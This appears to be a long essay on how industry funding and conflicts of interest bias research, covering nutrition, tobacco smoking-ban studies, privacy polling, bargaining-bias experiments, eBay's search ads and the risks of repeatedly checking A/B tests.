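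In 1965 the foundation commissioned Harvard scientists to review research on diet and heart disease, for about $50,000 in 2016 dollars. One of them chaired the university's nutrition department and was an ad hoc member of the foundation's board. In *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz reconstructed the story from the foundation's papers. They conclude that the review singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar. The foundation had set the review's objective and seen drafts, but the article published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* did not mention its role. The journal did not require such disclosures until almost two decades later.

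It is less certain how much the money changed. *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk* acknowledges that some historians argue the industry took advantage of academics' existing preference for the fat hypothesis. If so, the Harvard scientists might have written much the same review without being paid. The foundation would still have gained from paying them, because a funded review gets written sooner and at greater length than one that scientists have to fit around other work.

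### Red meat and the choice of comparison

A more recent case shows that two groups of trials can both be sound and still leave opposite impressions. López-Moreno, Fresán and Marchena-Giráldez (2025), in *Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest*, reviewed 44 clinical trials of unprocessed red meat and risk factors for heart disease. According to the Oman Observer's *Is red meat bad for your heart?*, the 29 trials with meat industry funding all had favourable or neutral results, while the 15 independent trials all had neutral or unfavourable ones.

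The published abstract gives an odds ratio of 3.75 for a favourable or neutral result, with an interval from 1.62 to 8.67, but this must be a risk ratio. If none of the 29 industry trials was unfavourable, the odds ratio would be infinite, whereas the risk ratio would be 3.75 if 4 of the 15 independent trials were neutral (100% divided by 27%). "Nearly four times as likely" is therefore a fair description.

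Nestle (2025), in *Industry-funding analysis of the week*, presents the review by López-Moreno and colleagues as an example of the funding effect. The likely mechanism is design bias, because the review found that industry-funded trials compared red meat with other animal protein. A trial that replaces beef with chicken may correctly find little difference, even if replacing it with beans would have lowered the risk. Someone deciding whether to eat less meat needs both comparisons, but the meat industry has a reason to fund only the first. López-Moreno and colleagues also rated the quality of the evidence as low or very low, so the independent trials don't firmly prove harm either.

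### Exercise and the consumer's part

A company can fund good studies of something else instead of a flattering study of its own product. In 2015 the *New York Times* reported that Coca-Cola had given money to the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists who argued that the public worried too much about diet and too little about exercise. Exercise does affect health, and research on it needs funding. But if people gain weight because they sit too much, the remedy is for them to move more, and Coca-Cola doesn't have to change its drinks.

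Suppose, for example, that there are 100 studies of obesity, 60 on diet and 40 on exercise, and a drinks company then pays for another 100 on exercise. Diet falls from 60% of the research to 30%, though nobody has altered or withheld a result. The usual way of measuring the funding effect would miss this change because it leaves out studies that reach no conclusion about soft drinks, such as those on exercise.

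The sugar industry had used a similar approach to tooth decay. It could hardly deny that sugar damages teeth, so it promoted research on ways to reduce the damage, such as a vaccine against tooth decay, over research on eating less sugar. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* traces this effort through 319 documents from the papers of a chemist who had advised the industry, and describes its influence on a federal research programme that began in 1971. A technology company could likewise study how users might manage their own habits without examining how its product contributes to them.

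### How strong the nutrition evidence is

These cases are striking partly because researchers looked where they expected to find problems. Chartres and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies*, searched for every quantitative comparison of industry-funded and other nutrition research and found 12. Eight of these, covering 340 studies, could be combined to compare the studies' conclusions. Industry-funded studies were more likely to favour the sponsor, with a risk ratio of 1.31, but the confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 1.72, so the result is also consistent with no effect.

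The evidence on results was even more limited than the evidence on conclusions. Two reports looked at whether industry-funded studies had more statistically significant results, and neither found a link. One report on soft drinks found that industry-funded studies showed smaller harmful effects on calorie intake and body weight. None of the five reports that assessed methods found a difference in quality.

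Chartres and colleagues concluded that the evidence suggests a funding effect in nutrition research but doesn't establish one. That seems right, though their pooled ratio contradicts other findings less than it appears to. Cochrane's ratio for conclusions in drug and device research was almost the same, at 1.34, with a narrower interval because it drew on more evidence. None of the 16 industry-funded drink studies reached an unfavourable conclusion, but 63% of the independent ones also avoided one, so the ratio between the two groups is only about 1.6. The pooled ratio for nutrition is compatible both with no effect and with an effect larger than in drug research.

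Another objection is that money isn't the only thing that biases researchers. A nutritionist who has spent twenty years arguing that sugar is dangerous has a reputation to protect, and may interpret a doubtful study to fit that view. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues concede that the independent authors in their comparison could be the biased ones. They think this is unlikely because the largest and best trials in children, which came after most of the reviews, also pointed to harm.

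Lesser and colleagues reply that scientists' personal convictions tend to cancel out, because one scientist can build a career on a theory and another on refuting it, while a sponsor's interest pushes in the same direction year after year. They cite a study of trials in the *British Medical Journal* that found authors' conclusions were associated with their financial interests but not with their other declared interests. Krimsky adds that financial interests are avoidable in a way that hunches and enthusiasms are not, since many scientists work without a financial stake in their results.

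The reply works only if researchers in a field hold different convictions. When most of them have had the same teachers and use the same methods, they can all err in the same direction, as the historians suggest happened with dietary fat. Declared interests are also a poor measure of conviction, since few authors would think to declare a long-held belief. Still, the objection mostly shows that independent research can be biased too, and it gives no reason to think that a sponsor's money would reduce the bias.

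### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

Money and conviction can also work together, as in the industrial selection Holman and Bruner simulated. A simplified version with invented numbers shows each step, including what happens after the company stops paying.

Suppose a drink causes weight gain, and ten researchers study it. Five run long studies, of which 20% come out favourable to the drink. The other five run short studies, which often end before any weight gain shows, so 60% come out favourable. Each researcher has enough grant money for five studies a year. They all report every result, and the two rates stay constant.

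1. At first there are 25 long studies, of which 5 are favourable, and 25 short ones, of which 15 are. That makes 20 out of 50, or 40%.
2. The drink's maker pays each of the short-study researchers for five more studies a year. The field now produces 75 studies, 35 of them favourable (47%).
3. Three of the long-study researchers retire. The newcomers who replace them copy the most productive people in the field, who run short studies, and the company funds them as well. Now 50 of 90 studies are favourable (56%).
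4. The company stops paying. The eight short-study researchers go back to five studies each, and 26 of the field's 50 studies are favourable (52%).

A reader who counted studies would have first concluded that the drink probably causes weight gain, and later that it probably doesn't, even though no one lied or changed their mind. In the last step, no study had industry funding to disclose.

The same numbers expose a weakness in the usual measure of the funding effect:

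| Step | Industry-funded studies favourable | Other studies favourable | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. The company begins to pay | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 3. Newcomers copy the short method | 60% | 52% | 1.15 |
| 4. The company stops paying | none to count | 52% | none |

The measured funding effect shrinks when independent researchers adopt the method that the company preferred, even though the field has become more biased. A small gap between industry and independent research, like the one in nutrition, could therefore mean either that funding has little influence or that it has already shaped independent research as well. To tell which, researchers would have to look at which methods a field uses and how they came to dominate.

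The tobacco industry practiced selection when it searched for scientists who might make good witnesses, and this could account for part of the gap that Barnes and Bero found. Selection would also fit the historians' account of the Harvard review. It doesn't explain the missing data in the Japanese study or the findings that Philip Morris kept to itself, so the tobacco record includes both selection and deliberate deception.

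Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding, such as public money in place of the company's, can make matters worse if no one plans how to distribute it. In step 3 the short-study researchers produce 80 of the 90 studies, so a public agency that awarded grants in proportion to output would give them 89% of its money and strengthen the bias it meant to correct. To reduce the bias, the agency would have to fund the long studies deliberately, even though the researchers who run them have published less.

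Selection could go further inside a company that studies its own users. In the example, the researchers who ran long studies always had grants that the drink's maker did not control, whereas a company's analysts depend on their employer to fund all their work. If the developer of an assistant promotes teams that can show a benefit in a two-week test, its other analysts will learn to run two-week tests, and the year-long tests may stop. Every analyst could then honestly report that the tests show users are glad to get the messages.

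## Industry studies of what customers want

Companies also pay for research on what people want or would do, and two disputes over such questions have produced enough studies to compare. In the first, tobacco companies argued that diners would stop going to restaurants that banned smoking. In the second, advertisers argued that people like ads chosen to match their interests. Researchers could check the restaurant forecasts against tax records, but most of the evidence on advertising comes from polls.

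### Would smokers stay at home?

In 1987 Beverly Hills, California, banned smoking in all its restaurants. The Beverly Hills Restaurant Association soon announced that business had fallen by 30%, and the city allowed smoking sections again. A public relations firm working for the tobacco industry had created the association, and sales tax records later showed no such fall. Tobacco companies and their allies went on to predict heavy losses from similar laws elsewhere.

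Scollo, Lal and colleagues (2003), in *Review of the quality of studies on the economic effects*, looked for every English-language study of how smoking bans had affected, or would affect, restaurants, bars and similar businesses, and found 97 that qualified. Two of the researchers classified the methods and conclusions, and a third person did the same without knowing who had funded the studies or what the review was for. The researchers recorded the funders last, and where a study's funding was unclear, they contacted its authors and searched the tobacco industry's internal documents.

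The tobacco industry, or groups it supported, had backed 31 of the studies, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that bans hurt business. These numbers happen to match those in the passive-smoking reviews. None of the 60 independently funded studies found harm. Scollo and colleagues write in their abstract that the industry had supported every study that found harm, but this slightly overstates the result, because they could not establish who had paid for another six.

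The industry's studies used objective measures less often than independent studies did. Scollo and colleagues called a measure objective if an independent body had collected it routinely before and after the ban, such as sales declared for tax or jobs reported to a government agency. They counted forecasts and impressions as subjective, such as an owner's guess about next year's takings or a customer's statement about eating out less. Half of the independent studies used an objective measure, compared with 5 of the 31 industry studies.

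Forecasts can go wrong because researchers ask the wrong people. IARC's *Impact of smoke-free policies on businesses, the hospitality sector*, a review from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, describes a Hong Kong survey that asked current customers how they would respond to a smoking ban. The survey projected a fall in revenue of more than 10%. But current customers don't include the non-smokers who stay away because of the smoke. After Norway's ban in 2004, 42% of daily smokers said they went out less, while 18% of non-smokers said they went out more. Because there were many more non-smokers, the share of all adults who reported going out more was the same as the share who reported going out less, at 12%.

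Restaurant owners can misjudge how a smoking ban affects their business even after it is in place. When New York City restricted smoking in 1995, 35% of the restaurants covered by the law reported a drop in business. Such reports were about as common among restaurants the law exempted, with 34% of small restaurants and 36% of those that earned much of their income from alcohol also reporting a drop.

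Tax records can also mislead if a study covers too short a period. Scollo and Lal (2004), in *Summary of Studies Assessing the Economic Impact of Smoke-Free Policies*, include a study of Chico, California, where bars had to go smoke-free in January 1997. An analyst who looked only at 1997 could have blamed the ban for falling sales at places that served spirits, but the decline had begun in 1995.

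Scollo and colleagues therefore set three further tests for a sound study. It had to cover several years before the ban, separate the ban's effect from existing trends and random fluctuations, and allow for the state of the economy. Of the 97 studies, 21 used objective data and passed all three tests. All 21 had independent funding, and none found harm.

It would be easy to conclude that the industry found harm because it relied on opinions. Sorting the studies by both funder and measure shows that this can't be the whole explanation:

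| Funding | Found harm, using official records | Found harm, using only forecasts or impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry or groups it supported | 5 of 5 | 24 of 26 |
| Independent | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Unknown | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |

Independent researchers who asked for opinions also found no harm, even though many of them asked owners. The two groups of opinion studies must have differed in some other way, such as whom they asked, when they asked, how they worded the questions, or which results they released. Scollo and colleagues accept that selective publication could have happened on both sides. Tobacco companies would be unlikely to release studies that found no harm, and researchers who favoured bans might not submit studies that found harm. But Scollo and colleagues doubt they missed many findings of harm, because the industry had a strong reason to publicise them.

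### Later studies and the exception for gambling

By January 2008 there were 165 studies, which IARC sorted by method:

| Kind of study | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Official records, sound methods | 47 | 2 |
| Official records, weaker methods | 18 | 19 |
| Surveys of customers | 27 | 7 |
| Surveys of owners and managers | 19 | 26 |

Some independently funded studies had found harm by then, most notably to gambling businesses, but IARC still reports a strong association between industry funding and findings of harm.

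Larger studies of restaurants and bars have mostly agreed with the sound studies in the table. *The Economic Impact of Smoke-Free Laws on Restaurants and Bars* (Loomis, Shafer and van Hasselt, 2013) examined 216 American cities and counties over 11 years and found only one significant effect, a rise of about 1% in restaurant jobs in West Virginia. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the economic impact of smoking bans* (Cornelsen, McGowan and colleagues, 2014) pooled 39 studies and found no overall link between bans and sales or employment.

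Particular businesses can have losses even when the average effect is near zero. Cornelsen and colleagues found some differences between types of business that appeared to balance out, and Loomis and colleagues did not look at individual establishments. *Clearing the haze?* argues that newer studies show costs to bars, restaurants and casinos, and to their workers.

The evidence of losses is strongest for gambling. After Delaware banned smoking, one team found no effect on revenue from gambling machines at the state's racetracks. Another researcher adjusted the same data more fully for seasonal variation and found that revenue fell by nearly 13%. IARC considers the second analysis more appropriate. Stanton Glantz, a prominent advocate of smoking bans who had worked on Scollo's review, had helped to confirm the first result. In the Australian state of Victoria, spending on gambling machines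 fell by about 14% after a ban.

Nian, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *State of the evidence on economic impacts of smoke-free policies*, reviewed 37 studies of hotels, casinos and other tourism businesses. They classed 28 as showing neutral or positive effects, five as mixed and four as negative. They left out industry-funded studies, so they couldn't test for a funding effect.

They also seem to have judged unwelcome results more harshly. They fault the Victorian study for tracking spending too briefly and not controlling for outside factors, yet by IARC's account it covered more than three years after the ban and used South Australia as a comparison. They criticise the methods of the studies that found losses, but only 13 of all 37 studies had rigorous designs. Two of the researchers work in the World Health Organization's No Tobacco Unit. These problems do not make the forecasts of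 ruined restaurants credible.

### Customers who changed their minds

Laux (2018), in *The economic impact of smoke-free air laws on the restaurant and hospitality industries*, points out that a restaurant that could profit from a smoking ban should already have one, so in theory a law can only hurt restaurants. If bans cost restaurants nothing, it is odd that more of them didn't ban smoking before laws required it.

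Laux's main explanation is that customers' wishes depend on what they are used to. In a survey of American smokers, 17.5% of those who lived where restaurants allowed smoking supported a ban, compared with 65.5% of those who lived under a total ban. Some of that gap may have existed before the bans, since places where more smokers accept bans may be more likely to pass them. Laux also suggests that industry-funded claims misled restaurant owners, but finds this less convincing because many restaurants went smoke-free well before any law required it.

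This finding gives limited support to the developer in the earlier example, which keeps sending messages that a user has switched off. Smokers seem to have come round to a rule that many of them would have rejected, and users might come to like the messages too. But the case for smoking bans didn't depend on smokers liking them. The bans were mainly meant to protect other people's health, legislatures passed them openly, and anyone could check the forecasts against tax records. The developer would be overriding a user for the user's own supposed benefit, and it would hold nearly all the evidence.

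### Westin's three kinds of consumer

Tax records can't show whether people want personalised advertising, and no one seems to have collected privacy polls and counted their results by funder. Comparing a few well-known polls can show how a survey might produce a result that suits its sponsor, but not how often this happens.

The most influential polls were those of Alan Westin, an American legal scholar who ran dozens of privacy surveys between the late 1970s and the early 2000s. Many had corporate sponsors, including the credit bureau Equifax. Westin sorted people by whether they agreed with three statements:

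1. Consumers have lost control over how companies collect and use their information.
2. Most businesses handle that information properly.
3. Existing laws and practices protect privacy reasonably well.

Westin classed someone who agreed with the first statement and rejected the other two as a "privacy fundamentalist", and someone who gave the opposite answers as "unconcerned". Everyone else was a "pragmatist", whom he described as weighing the benefits of sharing information against the risks. The Niskanen Center's *Against Privacy Fundamentalism in the United States* puts the pragmatists at 50% to 65% of Americans and uses the categories to argue that more privacy isn't always better.

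Westin's category of pragmatists suited companies that collect data, because if most people weigh the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, it may be enough to publish a privacy policy and let them choose. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also adopted Westin's account in a report. *Chris Hoofnagle's comments on preliminary FTC report on protecting consumer privacy* (Dissent, 2011) quotes an objection by Hoofnagle, a legal scholar.

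None of the three statements is about whether a person weighs trade-offs. Respondents agree or disagree with each one, so there are eight possible combinations of answers. One combination classifies a person as a fundamentalist, one as unconcerned, and the other six as a pragmatist. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, about 75% would be classified as pragmatists, so a majority of pragmatists is weak evidence that most people make careful trade-offs.

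Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle & Urban Reexamine Alan Westin's Privacy Classifications of Consumers* describes a fuller test of Westin's model. Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban published it in 2014 after four years of national telephone surveys. They found that consumers often misunderstood what companies did with data and what the law protected. When asked directly about trading data for services, the people Westin called pragmatists didn't respond as his model predicted.

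Brandimarte and Acquisti, working with researchers at Google, surveyed 884 people online and found that Westin's categories did not predict what people said they would do. Martin and Nissenbaum, in *Measuring Privacy*, found that people's stated concern about privacy varied with the situation. They also found that people largely agreed on which uses of information were inappropriate, which Westin's categories obscure.

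### How two polls can find opposite majorities

The best-known academic surveys of personalised advertising are by the communication scholar Joseph Turow and various colleagues, including Bleakley. In 2009 the group asked Americans whether they wanted websites to show them ads tailored to their interests. Only 32% said yes, while 47% wanted tailored discounts and 40% wanted tailored news. When the group described three common ways of collecting the data, between 73% and 86% rejected tailored ads, depending on the method.

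In 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, an American trade body, commissioned a poll from Zogby Analytics that seemed to show the opposite. The poll asked people whether they would rather see ads for random products or ads that reflected their interests. About 68% chose ads that reflected their interests or a mixture of the two, and 16% chose random ads.

Both results could be accurate. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 30 like tailored ads, another 40 don't want them but find them less annoying than random ones, and the other 30 prefer random ads. Then 30 will say yes when asked whether they want tailored ads, but 70 will pick tailored ads when asked to choose between tailored and random ones. The trade body can report that most people prefer personalised advertising while its critics report that most people don't want it, without either side altering an answer.

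The second question treats advertising as inevitable and doesn't mention data collection. The first makes refusal seem to have no downside, since it doesn't say that websites might earn less or charge more. In *Privacy Again*, the economist Paul Rubin makes a related criticism of what appears to be the 2009 survey. He argues that people can't consistently ask for tailored information while forbidding websites to keep the data needed to tailor it, and that the survey should have asked about trade-offs. The inconsistency may be smaller than Rubin suggests, because the people who want discounts may not be the ones who object to data collection. But he is right that someone can dislike a practice and still accept it in return for something else.

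Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper did ask about trade-offs in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), and 91% of Americans disagreed that a discount was a fair exchange for companies collecting information about them without their knowledge. The words "without my knowing" probably account for some of that disagreement, since few people would approve of anything done to them in secret. Only 55% disagreed with a milder statement about a store using information it already had to improve its service. Independent researchers can also choose wording that favours the answer they expect.

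The same survey suggests that people may also hand over their data out of resignation. It classed 58% of respondents as resigned, meaning that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had accepted that they had little. A resigned user may click "agree" as readily as one who is happy with the exchange, so a company that records only the clicks can't tell them apart.

Turow, Lelkes and colleagues surveyed 2,014 American adults in autumn 2022 for *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*. They concluded that people didn't know enough to give genuine consent and didn't believe they could do anything about how companies use their data. This weakens the industry's claim that people have chosen to share their information. It also weakens the evidence from polls in which people reject data collection, because they may know just as little about what they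 are refusing.

The funder doesn't always predict the answer in these polls. ITIF's *New Survey Shows Some Privacy Scholars Lack Objectivity* attacks a Berkeley survey by Hoofnagle, Urban and Su Li that received money from Nokia. The survey found that Americans knew little about Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks websites not to follow people, but wanted it to stop websites from collecting tracking data. Google researchers also took part in the study that undermined Westin's categories. These examples don't rule out a funding effect, and a company's interests aren't always obvious. As a phone maker, Nokia may have had less to lose than an advertising company.

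### What happened when iPhones began to ask

Polls record what people say about hypothetical choices, but in April 2021 Apple gave iPhone users a real one by requiring apps to ask before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. A year later, the analytics firm Flurry reported that about 25% of users worldwide and 18% in the United States allowed tracking. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising for app makers, reported a rate of around 46%.

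Opt-in rates depend on which apps a firm covers and whom it counts. Suppose that 20 of 100 people have set their phones to refuse all such requests, and that 32 of the other 80 agree when an app asks. The opt-in rate is then 40% among those who saw the question but 32% among everyone. An advertising firm that wants to reassure its clients can quote 40%, while a privacy campaigner can quote 32%.

By either firm's figures, most people did not agree to be tracked. This is good evidence against the argument that people must have been content with tracking because they had not turned it off. Before 2021, an iPhone allowed tracking unless its owner found and changed the right setting, which most had not done. When Apple made apps ask permission, many of these owners refused, so their earlier inaction was weak evidence of what they wanted.

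The prompt is still an imperfect test. Apple wrote the question and also sells advertising, so it had an interest in how people answered. Users decide whether an app may "track" them, which sounds worse than deciding whether they would like more relevant ads. App makers can add their own message arguing for consent. Users also lose nothing right away by refusing, since the app has to keep working, so the answers don't show how many people would accept tracking to avoid a fee.

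Most users also have little idea what will happen to their data. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* that privacy decisions stem from this kind of uncertainty, which individuals can't remove on their own. If so, choosing "allow" or "don't allow" doesn't show a settled opinion of personalised advertising. Cofone recommends rules that make the risks clearer and let arrangements change with circumstances.

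The assistant's developer could similarly argue that the user who switched off the messages may not have known which ones would stop, and might have kept a few of them. That would be a reason to describe the messages more clearly and ask again. It wouldn't show that the user wants them, just as leaving an iPhone's tracking switched on didn't show that its owner wanted to be tracked.

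## How people with a stake misjudge evidence without meaning to

A drug company publishes trials partly to sell its drug, so an error in the drug's favour can earn the company money. The developer of an assistant uses internal A/B tests to decide what to build, and if it wrongly concludes that users like the assistant's messages, some users may leave. The developer should therefore want accurate results, and this is the strongest objection to comparing its research with sponsored drug trials.

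The objection has some force, since Facebook's data scientists ran their notification experiment for a year and accepted a result that contradicted the early figures. But people in a company have different roles and aims. An analyst forms a belief about what the data mean, the analyst's team wants to show that its work succeeded, and the company decides what to tell the public. Managers who want the truth will get it only if the people reporting to them can judge the evidence fairly and have no reason to slant it.

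### One lawsuit, read from two sides

The best-known experiment on this kind of judgement used a lawsuit over a road accident. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. One student played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. They had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. If they failed, the driver had to pay the $30,560 that a judge had awarded after reading the same material. The students didn't know the amount of the award.

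The students bargained for small but real stakes (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to them, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. Before bargaining, they guessed the judge's award and earned a $1 bonus if they came within $5,000 of it, which gave them a reason to guess honestly.

Of the pairs who learned their roles before they read the testimony, 28% failed to settle, compared with only 6% of the pairs who read it first and learned their roles just before they bargained.

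Both groups knew their side by the time they bargained, so they had the same reason to be tough. They differed only in whether they knew their side while they were reading. In earlier experiments, pairs with very different guesses had settled less often, but that may have been because stubborn people also tend to be optimistic about their chances. Varying when the students learned their side rules out that explanation. The students who read before learning their side went on to settle easily, which also suggests that a view people form before they have a stake can last after they have one.

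*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. It also describes a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Researchers asked each side which other school districts were comparable to its own, and each tended to name districts that supported its position. An assistant's developer makes a similar choice when it decides which users are comparable to the one who switched off the messages. The field study is weaker evidence than the experiment because negotiators may have given answers they thought would help them, regardless of what they believed.

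Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the lawsuit experiment on computers, with mixed results. They again found fewer settlements when people knew their role before reading, but the effect was much smaller, and their statistical comparison of the two hypotheses put most of the weight on no effect. They still call the replication successful. That seems generous for the settlement result, although they also found that students' tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the difference they did find.

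A failed settlement is only an indirect sign of bias, but more recent evidence measures the judgements themselves. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a classroom exercise in which law students argued a real insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. Students were randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as judges. Afterwards, all 391 predicted anonymously which side would win. More than half of those who had represented the government predicted a government win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had represented the defendant. The students who had acted as judges fell in between.

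Nobody knows the true chance that the government would have won, but it was the same for everyone, so if two randomly chosen groups give systematically different predictions, at least one must be wrong. A company could use the same reasoning to check its analysts without knowing what users really want. It could give two groups of analysts the same data, tell one group that its own team had built the feature and the other that a rival team had, and compare their conclusions.

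Most of Spamann's students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. Those who had known their roles for five days favored their own side less, if anything, though they also had different reading material. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" because the students had nothing to gain once the argument was over. People who argue for a side may build a coherent story that they can't later set aside. If so, an analyst who has spent months defending a feature could misread the data on it without a bonus at stake or even a wish for a particular result.

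### Paying people to be accurate

Spamann's students had no reward for a correct prediction, so the experiment doesn't fully answer the objection. The developer's supporters could reply that people would be more careful if they had something to lose by being wrong. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) attributes this assumption to traditional economic models and reports three experiments that tested it.

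The first study involved 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. They read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether to approve the company's accounts. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved the accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The difference was only narrowly statistically significant, and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the groups.

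These auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. Their previous employer, Arthur Andersen, had recently collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed included the words "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. However, the cases were hypothetical, and nobody paid them for accurate answers.

The other two experiments added payment for accuracy, but their participants had answered newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. They worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients publicly. Then each agent wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. An agent whose figure came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation earned an extra $3.

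| Average private valuation | Buyers' agents | Expert panel | Sellers' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | $9.8 million | $14 million | $17.6 million |
| Third experiment | $11.3 million | $14 million | $16.5 million |

An agent who was only exaggerating for the client's benefit would have stopped in private, where exaggerating could only cost money. In the third experiment, 57% of the agents also bet that their figures were within $1.5 million of the experts' figures, but only 25% were. Most of the agents seem to have believed what they wrote.

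In the second experiment, the buyers' agents knew that their role had biased them but underestimated how much. They estimated that it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were about $4.2 million below the experts'. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, had earlier used the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest can compromise professionals without their noticing.

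The second experiment also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would give them more business. The type of pay made no detectable difference to the private valuations, and agents on a fixed fee also leaned towards their clients. With only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. Still, it suggests that paying analysts a flat salary would not be enough to make them neutral.

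The result calls for caution because three dollars is a weak incentive, and a company that stands to lose millions might make its analysts try much harder. The agents had also seen their client's estimate before giving their own, so some may have started from that number. Moore and colleagues checked for this in the second experiment and found that the agent's side still mattered after accounting for the client's estimate. An analyst who reads a product team's summary before looking at the data is in much the same position as these agents.

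Warnings do little to help. Spamann reminded some of the students in a message that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, but this had no detectable effect. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), a follow-up to the lawsuit experiment, reports that telling people about the bias had made no difference either. They expected their opponent to be biased but thought that they were immune themselves.

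Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case is more demanding, and it did work. Babcock and colleagues had some of the business students in their experiment do this before bargaining. Only 1 of those 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with 9 of the 26 pairs that didn't do the exercise. The average gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award was about $4,700 with the exercise and $21,800 without it. The samples were small, and the students may have guessed what the experimenters hoped for. But the exercise takes little time, and a company could ask its analysts to write down the best case against a feature before they see the results.

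### eBay's advertisements for itself

These experiments show that a person can sincerely misjudge evidence even when offered a small reward for accuracy. Companies have much more at stake, and they can replace an analyst who keeps getting things wrong. But eBay's search advertising shows that a company's costly mistake can still last for years.

Someone who typed "eBay shoes" into a search engine would usually see a paid link to eBay at the top of the page and a free link just below it. eBay paid for each click on the paid link. Someone who searches for eBay by name is probably going there anyway, and can click the free link if the ad is missing. The ads still did very well by the usual measures, because many people clicked them and each click was cheap.

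To find out how much its search ads contributed, eBay had to switch them off, which it did for several weeks in the spring of 2012. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that the ads on eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. According to *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices* (Rao and Simonov, 2018), eBay then stopped buying those ads and saved more than $50 million a year.

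An example shows how far wrong the usual measures can be. Rao and Simonov cite an earlier study of companies whose rivals were not advertising on their name. An ad seemed to raise the chance of a visit by 40 percentage points, but the true increase was 1.4 points. Suppose that 1,000 people search for such a company and that each click on its ad costs 5 cents:

| | Clicks on the ad | Clicks on the free link | Total visits | Cost |
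|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad on | 400 | 400 | 800 | $20 |
| Ad off | 0 | 786 | 786 | $0 |

The company paid $20 for 14 extra visitors, or about $1.43 each, but its advertising report shows 400 visitors at 5 cents each. Every number in the report is correct, and collecting more of the same data would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

Specialists in search advertising objected that eBay was a poor guide for other companies. Search Engine Watch's *eBay vs. PPC* points out that eBay is so well known that it can manage without Google's ads, and argues that eBay's ads had performed poorly in the past. The first point is a good one. A company may also be right to pay for ads on its own name when a rival is bidding for it, since the study that Rao and Simonov cite found that a rival in the top position takes about 18% of the clicks, compared with 2% or 3% lower down.

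### Why the mistake lasted

A company could make eBay's mistake without bias, because the click figures looked good and only an experiment could show the true effect. If that fully explained the mistake, other companies should have reacted strongly when the result became public in March 2013. The *Harvard Business Review*, the BBC and *The Economist* all covered it, and advertisers could easily copy the test by pausing their ads, which required no extra programming.

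Rao and Simonov followed about a thousand companies that advertised on Bing to see how they responded to eBay's finding that ads on searches for its own name had almost no effect. Among companies that, like eBay, rarely faced rival ads on their own name, only about 11% stopped buying such ads in response. The companies didn't start running more experiments either. Yet 72% of the 395 companies with little competition had at some point changed their advertising sharply enough that they could estimate its effect from their own data. Companies whose data showed that the ads did almost nothing were just as likely to keep buying them as companies whose ads worked.

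Rao and Simonov suggest that the managers' incentives may explain this. Marketing managers usually decide how much to spend on ads and also report on how well the ads work. The company would benefit from knowing the truth, but an experiment might show that the managers had wasted money for years, and it might lead to a smaller budget. A chief financial officer would have more reason to want the answer but rarely looks at search ads.

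This account is plausible, but the data don't prove it. Rao and Simonov had data on what companies bought but not on what their managers thought. They acknowledge that the sharp changes may not have been deliberate experiments, in which case nobody may have analysed them, and that analysts may have misread those that were. There is also no direct evidence that such incentives kept eBay's ads running. eBay did eventually run the test and act on it, which supports the view that companies want the truth, although this took a long time and a great deal of money.

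### Stopping a test when it looks good

eBay's mistake came from relying on clicks instead of an experiment, but a team can also misuse an experiment. Many testing tools let a team watch the results come in day by day, and it's tempting to stop as soon as the new version is ahead by a statistically significant margin. The usual 5% threshold assumes that the team looks only once, at a point it chose in advance. Each extra look gives chance another opportunity to produce a false result. For a change that has no effect at all, the approximate risks are:

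| Evenly spaced looks at the data | Chance that at least one look shows a significant difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

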